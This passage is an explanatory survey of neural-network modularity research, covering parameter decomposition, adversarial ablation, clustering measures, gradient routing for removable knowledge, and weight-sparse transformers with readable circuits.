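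The directions didn't interfere with one another, however. Steering two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Suppose one direction raises the score for "past tense" by 2 and the score for "positive" by 1, while another raises only "positive", by 3. Steering both raises "past tense" by 2 and "positive" by 4. The effects add up exactly, but the first direction still can't change tense without changing sentiment.

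Part of the contrast with the recurrent networks may come from the methods. Saha and colleagues removed activity, while steering at five times the normal maximum may put a model into a state it never reaches by itself. They also trained each block to support its task, while a direction chosen for its correlation with a concept may not be the one the model uses. The steering experiment was also small, with four concepts and artificial sentences. Still, it shows that having separate directions in one layer isn't enough to change one feature without affecting others. Later layers can use a single direction for several purposes, so an experimenter has to check the effect on the other features at the output.

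### Splitting the weights into components

Removing a direction doesn't make a network smaller, either. In the two-neuron example, removing A leaves B in n1 and −B in n2, so both neurons are still active. To get a one-feature network, an experimenter also has to separate the weights.

Suppose the next layer simply copies n1 and n2. Its weight matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only two weights aren't zero, and both features need both of them, so no mask can separate A from B. But the matrix is also the sum of two others:

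- an A component with the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5)
- a B component with the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

| Features present | Input | Output of A component | Output of B component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| A and B | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Deleting the A component removes A and leaves B untouched. This is the idea behind parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix of a trained network into a sum of rank-one matrices, called components. Each component responds to a single direction in its input and produces output in a single direction. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so the method can also handle features in superposition. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each component by the direction it reads, the direction it writes and the contexts in which it matters.

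A matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. The copying layer is also the sum of a component for n1 and one for n2, but an input with only A then needs both. With the A and B components, that input needs only one. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for components such that each input needs as few of them as possible.

The method has developed quickly. In the first version, from early 2025, every component was as large as the whole network, which made the method very expensive. A second version later that year introduced rank-one components, but researchers tested both mainly on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to decompose a whole language model. Their method repeats these steps:

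1. Write each weight matrix as the sum of its components and a remainder, so that the total always equals the original matrix.
2. Use a second network to estimate how important each component is for the current word, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential).
3. Multiply each component by a strength between its importance and 1. An essential component keeps its full strength, while one that isn't needed can have any strength from 0 to 1. The remainder can have any strength too.
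4. Run the model with the altered weights and measure how far its predictions are from the original ones.
5. Adjust the components and the importance estimates to bring the predictions closer, with penalties for marking many components as important and for a large remainder.

As a formula, the altered matrix is

W′ = Σ m_c · u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ · Δ

where v_c is the direction that component c reads, u_c is the direction it writes, m_c is its strength, and Δ is the remainder with strength m_Δ.

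### Removing components in the most damaging way

In the third step, the method chooses some of the strengths at random and others adversarially, by searching for the combination that does the most damage. Suppose that, for some input, one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a less demanding method might mark both as unimportant. The adversarial search would remove only one, changing the output by 3.

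This test also guards against components that have nothing to do with how the network works. You could invent a separate component for each training example that produces the right output for that example and does nothing else useful. This lookup table would pass perfectly if the method always removed all the other components, but an adversary leaves some of them switched on, and they spoil the output.

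Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 components, and the method used 9,972. On average, only 205 of these were important for any one word. With just the important components, the model predicted text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. Allowing for more components in further runs didn't increase the number used, which suggests that this number isn't simply determined by how many are allowed.

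The components did less well against a stronger adversary. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging strengths, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, and the output no longer resembled the original. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant components can therefore do a lot of damage. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, because an adversary can add up many tiny disturbances that would never normally occur together. But they would like theirs to be more robust, and they don't know how much robustness is enough.

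They also used adversarial removal to find the components behind single predictions. Given "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. A search without an adversary reduced the model to six components, which together gave "her" a probability of 90%. They formed two pathways: one carried the information that a princess is female, and the other recognised a verb that a pronoun often follows. But when an adversary chose which of the removed components to switch back on, and how strongly, the probability fell below 0.05%. A search with an adversary kept 150 components, and the adversary could then lower the probability only to 44%.

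For "The prince lost his crown", the same kind of search kept 160 components, including 95 of the 150 from the first sentence. The two predictions therefore share most of their components, but the components that carry the information about gender differ.

Bushnaq and colleagues think that many published subnetworks have the same problem as the six-component version, because their masks were trained without an adversary. As evidence, they note that such small sets of components often do better on the task than the full model. This matters less to someone who only wants a small detector, since the removed parts will stay off.

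Loss-landscape methods look for similar structure using gradients instead of ablations. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights. Suppose you add 0.1 to the first weight in a row of the copying layer and subtract 0.1 from the second. For an input with only A, which is (1, 1), the output stays the same, so the landscape for that input is flat in that direction. For an input with only B, which is (1, −1), the output changes by 0.2. A direction that is flat for most inputs and steep for a few is a candidate for a component. Like attribution scores, gradients take little compute but may not predict the effect of removing a component altogether.

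### Two Python libraries

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation, much of it spent on abilities that the experimenter may not care about. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) therefore decompose only the parts of a model that process chosen inputs, called the target data, and leave everything else in the remainder.

Running the ordinary method on the target data alone doesn't work well. In the copying layer, suppose the target data contain only A, so the input is always (1, 1). A component with the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) gives the right output, (1, 1). But it depends on n1, which also responds to B, so subtracting the component from the layer changes the output for B alone from (1, −1) to (0, −2).

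Vigouroux and Sharkey solve this by alternating between target data and ordinary text. On target data, an adversary can weaken or remove the remainder, so the components can't rely on it. On ordinary text, the remainder is always fully on. The penalty for important components applies to both kinds of data, which pushes the components to be inactive on ordinary text wherever possible. In the example, the best component then outputs zero for B, which makes it the A component with the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). On a toy model with 100 features, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose three as the target and recovered exactly the three right components, in about a fifth of the training steps a full decomposition needed.

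They then turned to the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. The target was just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". NumPy and pandas are popular Python libraries, and programmers nearly always shorten their names to "np" and "pd", which the model had learned. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model for both prompts together and for each one separately, then matched the components:

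| Components from the joint decomposition | Number |
|---|---|
| Matched only the numpy decomposition | 18 |
| Matched only the pandas decomposition | 19 |
| Matched both | 32 |
| Matched neither | 8 |

The two completions therefore share many components, but each also has its own. Repeating the joint decomposition from a different random start gave similar components, especially in the directions they read.

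The exact numbers are less meaningful than they seem. The decomposition here uses 77 components for these two prompts, while the full decomposition of the same model uses 1,708. With so little target data, the method can merge components that are always active together in that data. Experimenters therefore have to choose target data that vary in whatever ways matter.

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested the components more directly in a larger, 12-layer model by removing each of the 248 that the method found, one at a time. Some removals affected only "np", others only "pd", and the rest both. This is a double dissociation between two very similar pieces of knowledge. Removing the components specific to the two completions erased both completions and barely changed the predictions for other text, with a KL divergence below 0.01. Removing components from a decomposition done without ordinary text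 had severe side effects.

They also exchanged the two completions by picking two pairs of components, each with one member for numpy and one for pandas, and swapping the directions that the members of each pair write. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", even in the middle of real code. Predictions for most other words hardly changed, including "np" and "pd" in unrelated contexts. Training did not reward the components for being exchangeable, so this is good evidence that they correspond to something the model uses. However, Vigouroux and Sharkey describe these short, memorised phrases as a relatively easy target, and expect knowledge about the world to be harder to remove.

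Ordinary training can have fewer side effects than editing components. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a single component by hand so that their model would complete emoticons such as ":)" with the letter "o" instead, and compared this with training a small add-on to one weight matrix. With 947 training examples, the add-on had fewer side effects than the hand edit. With only ten examples, it had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text. Editing components may therefore be most useful when there are few examples to train on.

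### Keeping CSS and removing CSS

Vigouroux and Sharkey set out to extract the four-layer model's ability to predict CSS, the language that controls the fonts, colours and layout of web pages. They used CSS code as the target data, after deleting the comments so that the components wouldn't have to handle English. The method found 1,638 components, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition, and needed about 7% as much computation.

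They then built a model from these components alone. On CSS, it was a recognisable but imperfect copy of the original model, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 between their predictions. For every other language they tried, the divergence was 2 or more, and the new model tended to repeat one common word, such as "the" in English and "count" in Python. Where the original model is certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.6 means that the new model gives that word a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 2 means 14%.

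It is also a smaller network, but not strictly a subnetwork, because its weights are sums of components rather than a selection of the original weights. Each component consists of two lists totalling at most 3,840 numbers, so all 1,638 components contain at most 6.3 million numbers, less than a quarter of the 28 million weights in the original layers.

Removing CSS from the original model was harder because many of the 1,638 components also process other text, so Vigouroux and Sharkey couldn't delete them all. Instead, they looked for components that were often active on CSS and rarely on anything else. One helped to predict units such as "px" after a number, and another was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Subtracting such a component from the model made its predictions worse for CSS and left them unchanged for other languages.

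Each of these examples removes a small piece of the ability and leaves the shared components in place. A model without any of the CSS-specific components might still predict CSS fairly well, or relearn it quickly. In the AND/XOR network, AND was likewise easy to extract but hard to remove, because XOR depended on it.

Decomposition can also miss spare copies. The penalty for important components, like the size penalty on a trained mask, favours keeping only one copy, so the other stays in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey demonstrated this with a toy model that had to copy a number. During training they switched off one of its two attention layers at random, which forced the model to learn the task in each layer. The decomposition then missed many of the relevant components.

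The test for hidden copies in the language models removes each component twice, once from the full model and once from a version containing only the active components. If the removal does noticeable harm in the reduced version but almost none in the full model, something in the full model is probably making up for the loss. The test works only for the small share of components that meet both conditions. It found signs of missing copies for CSS, but none for the two Python prompts. Deleting every CSS component on the list might therefore leave a working backup.

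These language models are all small. The largest has 12 layers and is about the size of GPT-2 Small. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that larger models may bring unforeseen problems.

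## What makes a network keep two features apart?

Whether two features end up on separate weights depends partly on luck. In Michaud and colleagues' parity experiments, the random starting weights could decide it even for two unrelated tasks. The training penalty, the data and the network's design also matter, and an experimenter controls all three.

### Penalties on the weights

Training often includes a penalty for large weights, and the formula for this penalty affects how a network spreads its work. Suppose that one weight of 1 would do the same job as two weights of 0.5:

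| Penalty for each weight | One weight of 1 | Two weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of its size | 1 | 1.41 |
| Its size (L1) | 1 | 1 |
| Its square (L2) | 1 | 0.5 |

The L2 penalty favours spreading the job over many weights, the square-root penalty favours concentrating it in a few, and the L1 penalty favours neither. But L1 pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is, so a weight that contributes little ends up at exactly zero. Under L2 the pull weakens as the weight shrinks, so the weight becomes small but usually not zero.

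*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* compares these penalties in networks that learned five calculations on two binary numbers a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). For each calculation, the researchers removed each weight in turn and measured how much the output changed. They then kept the weights with the largest effects, up to a quarter of each matrix. Without a penalty, these subnetworks only partly preserved their calculations. With a strong L1 penalty, they were almost as accurate as the full network, used far fewer weights and did worse on the other calculations. The square-root penalty also gave small, accurate subnetworks, while the L2 penalty gave larger, less accurate ones.

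Most of the separation was in the later layers. One score measures how strongly each weight's importance is concentrated on a single calculation. For the weights into the last hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong L1 penalty. The weights into the first hidden layer stayed much less specialised, perhaps because every calculation needs similar information about the input.

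The researchers also fed the addition subnetwork's answer, together with a, into the multiplication subnetwork, which gave a(a + b) without further training. With strong L1 penalties, this was at least as accurate as the full network's own answer, so the subnetworks can be reused. However, the main tests kept one calculation's weights and removed the rest, so they don't show whether the other calculations would still work if only that calculation's weights were removed.

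### Which combinations occur in the data

The data can also favour separation. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues worked out exactly when it does so in an idealised network (*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, 2024). The network must encode several quantities so that a linear readout can recover them all, using no negative activations and as little energy as possible. Energy here is the average sum of squared activations plus a penalty on squared weights.

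Two datasets each contain two quantities, s1 and s2. In the square dataset, each quantity is −1 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. In each example of the diamond dataset, one quantity is 0 and the other is −1 or 1. The quantities are uncorrelated in both datasets.

A separate code has one neuron for each feature, with activations s1 + 1 and s2 + 1, where adding 1 keeps them from going negative. A mixed code has activations (s1 + s2 + b)/√2 and (s1 − s2 + b)/√2, where b is the smallest constant that keeps both from going negative. The two codes have the same sum of squared weights, so only the activations determine which has the lower penalty.

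| Dataset | Value of b | Average squared activations, separate code | Average squared activations, mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Diamond | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the square dataset, both quantities can be at their lowest at once, so a neuron that mixes them needs a large constant to stay above zero. In the diamond dataset, they are never both at their lowest at once, and mixing them saves energy.

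For the general condition, measure each quantity from its average, and reverse its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The best code keeps two quantities on separate neurons if and only if, for every pair of nonzero weights w1 and w2,

(min(w1·s1 + w2·s2))² + 2·w1·w2·⟨s1·s2⟩ > (w1·min s1)² + (w2·min s2)²

where min is the lowest value in the dataset and ⟨s1·s2⟩ is the average product. With both weights equal to 1, the square dataset gives 4 > 2, as required, but the diamond gives 1 > 2, which is false.

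For two yes-or-no features, the condition holds whenever all four combinations occur, even if some are rare. Suppose a dog-and-cat network is trained on equal numbers of photographs with only a dog, only a cat, and both. The condition then fails, so the best code mixes the features. If some photographs with neither animal were added, the best code would keep them separate.

Dorrell and colleagues found the same tendency in ordinary nonlinear networks. In one experiment, each image had a single lit pixel, and the network had to output which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. When the two answers varied independently, different hidden neurons encoded them, but only if training penalised large activations and weights. Leaving out extreme combinations of the two answers made neurons mix them. Neurons mixed them less when the answers had a similar amount of statistical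 dependence but every extreme combination was kept.

The result relies on activations that can't be negative. This may be one reason the softplus networks in Saha and colleagues' experiments had more specialised neurons than the tanh networks. The result also concerns the neurons of one layer, and doesn't show whether the earlier weights feeding them are separate.

### Clusters of neurons

Researchers can look for separate parts of a network without choosing features in advance by treating the network as a graph. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) linked neurons in neighbouring layers, setting each link's strength to the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons. They then used a standard algorithm to divide the neurons into groups with strong links inside and weak links between. They scored each division by its normalised cut, or n-cut,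 which divides the total strength of the links leaving each group by the sum of its neurons' link strengths, then adds up the results for all groups. Two groups with no links between them would score 0.

In the AND/XOR network, the best division into two groups puts x1, x2 and h1 in one and h2 and both outputs in the other. The links between the groups have a total strength of 3, and the n-cut is 3/7 + 3/9 = 0.76. This division gives little information about the two features, because the AND output and the XOR output are in the same group.

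Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. This control matters because a network with a few large weights and many small ones will look somewhat clustered wherever the large weights are. All six ImageNet networks they tested were more clustered than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks varied:

- Training plain layered networks with dropout made them more clustered, both in absolute terms and compared with shuffled copies. Lange et al., in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, likewise found that dropout greatly increased modularity, while penalties on weights had more modest effects.
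- Pruning lowered the n-cut of plain layered networks. In small convolutional networks, it didn't make the clusters any stronger than those in shuffled copies.
- Some networks received two digits side by side and had to add them, keeping only the last digit of the sum. They were more clustered, relative to shuffled copies, than networks that saw the same digit twice and only had to name it. Adding two different digits presumably encourages a network to process each half of the image separately.

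A network can be more clustered than a shuffled one and still not be very clustered. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues confirmed this in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) with a simpler measure, C, the share of a layer's squared weights that lie inside clusters. If a layer has two weights of 3 inside clusters and two weights of 1 between them, C is (9 + 9)/(9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.9. A random division into two clusters gives about 0.5. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the best division they found gave only 0.6.

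The results also depend on the definition of a cluster. Lange et al. grouped neurons by how they respond to inputs and, separately, by how they affect outputs, and found that the two groupings agreed little. Scores can also mislead when there is only one module. The modularity score in *Neural Sculpting* (2023) is always 0 for a single cluster, however closely its neurons belong together, so the method needs extra tests to decide whether to divide a group.

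### Penalising links between clusters

Training can reward clustering directly. Golechha and colleagues assigned the neurons of a layer to four equal clusters in advance, then trained the network to minimise

error − λ·C

where λ sets how much clustering counts. A one-layer transformer learned addition with remainders perfectly even when its clusters became completely separate. On CIFAR-10, the circuits for individual categories also became smaller. Those in a network trained without the clustering term had 61% more weights on average.

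The clusters did not become more specialised, however. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but arbitrary clusters in an ordinary network specialised about as much. Clusters in the language models tested showed little or no specialisation, with or without the clustering term. This is unsurprising, since the term C rewards weak links between clusters regardless of which features they detect. Two clusters that each contain half of a dog detector and half of a cat detector would score as well as one for dogs and one for cats.

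Building a network from separate modules is generally not enough to make its functions separate. Béna and Goodman tested this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* and found an exception only when the structural separation was extreme. Filan and colleagues found that Inception-V3, an image network with parallel branches, was strongly clustered, probably because of that design, but the clustering measurement doesn't show what each branch does.

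### Gradient routing

To put a chosen feature in a chosen place, training has to use labels for that feature. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which weights each example can change:

1. Reserve a region of the network for the feature, such as a few neurons in each layer.
2. Run every example through the whole network as usual.
3. For examples labelled with the feature, block the gradients outside the region, so that only the region learns from them. Train on the other examples normally.
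4. After training, delete the region. If this damages other abilities, repair them with a little further training on other data.

Suppose a dog detector's output for a dog photograph is the sum of two weights that both start at 0, and the correct output is 1. Ordinary training changes both weights equally until each is 0.5, so deleting one leaves half the output. If training on dog photographs can change only the first weight, it reaches 1 while the other stays at 0. Deleting the first weight then removes the whole output.

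Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. Theirs compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They used images of 0 to 4 to train only the first half of the list, and images of 5 to 9 to train only the second half. An L1 penalty on the numbers encouraged each half to specialise.

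To check the result, they trained another decoder to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. It reproduced 5 to 9 well but drew almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Labels alone wouldn't have achieved this, since when they trained an ordinary autoencoder on only five of the digits, its list also contained enough information to reconstruct the other five.

In a small language model, researchers routed words from stories that mentioned forests or trees to extra neurons and later deleted those neurons. The loss on such stories was then 1.91, compared with 1.47 for an ordinary model, and retraining the model on them was almost as hard as training a model that had never seen any. The loss on other stories also rose, from 1.59 to 1.67. Stories that mentioned forests or trees made up 21% of the training data, and the increase in loss on other stories almost disappeared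 when that share was 5% or less.

They then trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology, including "virus" and "genome". At first, deleting the region hurt the model slightly more on ordinary web text than on texts about hazardous biology, so the region handled much more than virology. They briefly trained the model on ordinary text to repair the damage, then retrained it on two of the biology texts. Compared with before the deletion, its loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the measurement hardly changed the result.

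The method therefore moved more than the labelled words into the region, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the region contains useful features for a subject, it also becomes active on unlabelled examples of that subject. It then receives a large share of the gradients from those examples, which strengthens its features further. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

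### Routing compared with filtering

A developer who has labels could simply leave the labelled data out of training. This is simpler than routing, but any examples the labels miss can teach the model the unwanted knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested whether absorption makes routing more tolerant of such mistakes. Their version of the method handles three kinds of example differently:

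| Example | Weights used | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | all | reserved only |
| Labelled as wanted | all except the reserved ones | all except the reserved ones |
| Uncertain | all | all |

Running some wanted examples without the reserved weights trains the rest of the network to work without them. The method also masks the gradients of the weights, whereas the earlier version blocked gradients at the neurons' activations. Blocking at the activations changes the gradients that reach earlier layers and still lets unwanted examples update some weights outside the reserved region.

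The researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as unwanted and leaving 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words), unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If they had only filtered out the labelled Spanish before training, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens. This leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

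They next trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. A weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Routing removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It kept more knowledge of the related subjects than the strict filter did, but less than the weak one. Routing made the model slightly worse overall, by about as much as wasting 5% of the training compute would.

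The researchers also measured how much biology text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model:

| Method | Tokens of biology text |
|---|---|
| RMU (removal after ordinary training) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Routing | 92 million |

Part of routing's advantage over the weak filter may come from the routed model's slightly worse general knowledge. When relearning started from a weakly filtered model with equally poor general knowledge, that advantage disappeared in the later stages.

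#### Several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small MLP module for each restricted subject to every layer, next to a large core that is always on. A virology text runs through the core and the virology module. Training on this text always updates the module but updates the core only sometimes, with a probability chosen in advance. A higher probability improves performance on virology but weakens the separation. During some training on general text, a randomly chosen module is also active, so the core learns to work with or without it.

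Roland and colleagues measure how well a model has learned a topic by the compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology texts as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. In a test on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics it kept, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On one of the removed topics, "a deadline or time limit", GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Neither method brings the ratio close to zero, because even a model trained without any text on a topic can predict much of that text from general patterns in language.

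They then trained 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering, even after a little retraining on the removed subjects. The same retraining mostly undid removal that was done after ordinary training. GRAM needed one training run to produce five versions of the model, where filtering needed five. The four modules also worked in combination, so a single run can produce 2⁴ = 16 versions.

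A simpler alternative did equally well in many of these tests. It trains the core without the restricted subjects, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each subject, using a method called LoRA. But the add-ons interfered with one another when several were on, and the alternative was less tolerant of missing labels. With half of the labels missing, these were the compute ratios on the removed subjects, where lower is better:

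| Method | Compute ratio |
|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.85 |
| LoRA add-ons | 0.85 |

In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM stayed close to filtering, and both removed knowledge more thoroughly as the models grew. The researchers could do only one run at each of the two largest sizes. They haven't tested how the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot would affect the separation. They also warn that when a restricted ability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, there may be no method that separates them cleanly. In the AND/XOR network, for example, routing AND to a removable region wouldn't help if XOR still had to use it.

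### Experts for each subject

A mixture-of-experts model has several blocks, called experts, side by side in a layer, and a small router learns which of them should process each token. Although the experts are separate blocks, Roland and colleagues note that learned routers don't reliably assign different subjects to different experts. The router is trained only to reduce the model's errors, and experts that specialise in punctuation or word endings may do that as well as experts that specialise in biology or law.

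DEMix, an earlier design, gives each subject one expert per layer and uses the text's subject label to choose between them. Disabling a subject's experts gives roughly the model that training without that subject would have produced. Keeping only one subject's experts and the layers that all subjects share gives a specialised model. However, DEMix has no expert common to all subjects, so each expert has to learn basic language from its own subject's texts. Roland and colleagues found that DEMix performs poorly when some subjects have little data, which is why GRAM has a core.

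Gradient routing can also train experts when few examples have labels. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a small grid containing a diamond and a ghost, with one expert for reaching each. The agent learned to reach both, and the labels determined only which expert received the gradients. With labels for 4% of the squares, removing the ghost expert made the agent go to the diamond 70% of the time, even in unlabelled cases where the ghost was closer. An agent that lost points for reaching a labelled ghost learned to avoid only labelled ghosts.

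### Transformers with very few weights

An experimenter can also make a network more likely to separate each feature by allowing it very few connections. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which describes transformers that OpenAI trained this way on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the share they kept from all the weights to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a feature over many neurons.

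Researchers tested sparse and ordinary models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model made it much worse at the task, so the model depended on those parts.

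The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections, including these nine. A person could plausibly inspect the other 32 to see what else the components do.

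Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and checks whether the result is high enough. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, which is good evidence that it uses the mechanism they found.

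When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and allowed fewer of them to be nonzero, the circuits got smaller but the model's predictions got worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improved both, but wide matrices take a lot of computation even when most of their entries are zero. Gao and colleagues call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models to imitate the internal activity of existing ordinary models, but the results were preliminary.

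In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) looked for neurons specific to 106 Python concepts in one of OpenAI's released sparse models. To separate a concept from its keyword, Wilam compared real uses of a word such as "break" with code in which the word appeared only in a comment, a string or a name. For six one-line statements, including "break" and "import", 10 of the 16 most strongly active neurons in one layer responded to the statement but not to the word alone. For built-in names such as "print", none of the 36 did. Wilam didn't remove any of these neurons, so the model may not need them.

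### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

In 2026, a researcher repeated the main experiment on three English tasks and confirmed that sparse models usually had smaller circuits than ordinary ones. The circuits were readable, but several tests suggested they didn't show how the full model worked.

In one test, the researcher made up a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went home" with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. No model would have learned this from ordinary text, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes (neurons and similar small parts) that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. The smaller number is some evidence that the model could already choose the right pronoun, but a small, accurate circuit doesn't prove this, because pruning also found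 one for the nonsense task.

Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him", to match the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders. A circuit could therefore follow either of two rules:

| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
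|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him |
| Mia | Leo | her | her |
| Leo | Peter | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | him |

The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right, so it can't have relied mainly on the opposite-gender rule. The researcher pruned it 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 of the circuits met the target on the original examples. Many of those 77 got nearly every same-gender sentence wrong. As with camels on sand, the original examples didn't distinguish the rules, so pruning could create a detector for the wrong one.

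Pruning also changed what individual parts of the model did. One attention head attended back to the person's name in the full model but gave equal attention to every word after pruning. It still worked because the remaining neurons carried little information about anything except names. One neuron detected questions only after pruning.

The researcher had set removed parts to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. The researcher acknowledged that averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. Pruning also shrank the activations, so a later rescaling step amplified the few useful signals that remained. Preventing this amplification gave much larger circuits, and made the pronoun circuits generalise better in the larger model but worse in the smaller one.

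A parameter decomposition researcher replied that the same thing happens when pruning large graphs of components. The researcher suggested using the remedy already used in decomposition, which is to remove random or adversarially chosen subsets of the discarded parts, with some limits on the adversary.

These criticisms concern the pruning method and leave open whether sparse training separates features. To settle that, someone would have to compare sparse and ordinary models again with a stricter pruning method and check whether the sparse models' circuits are still smaller.
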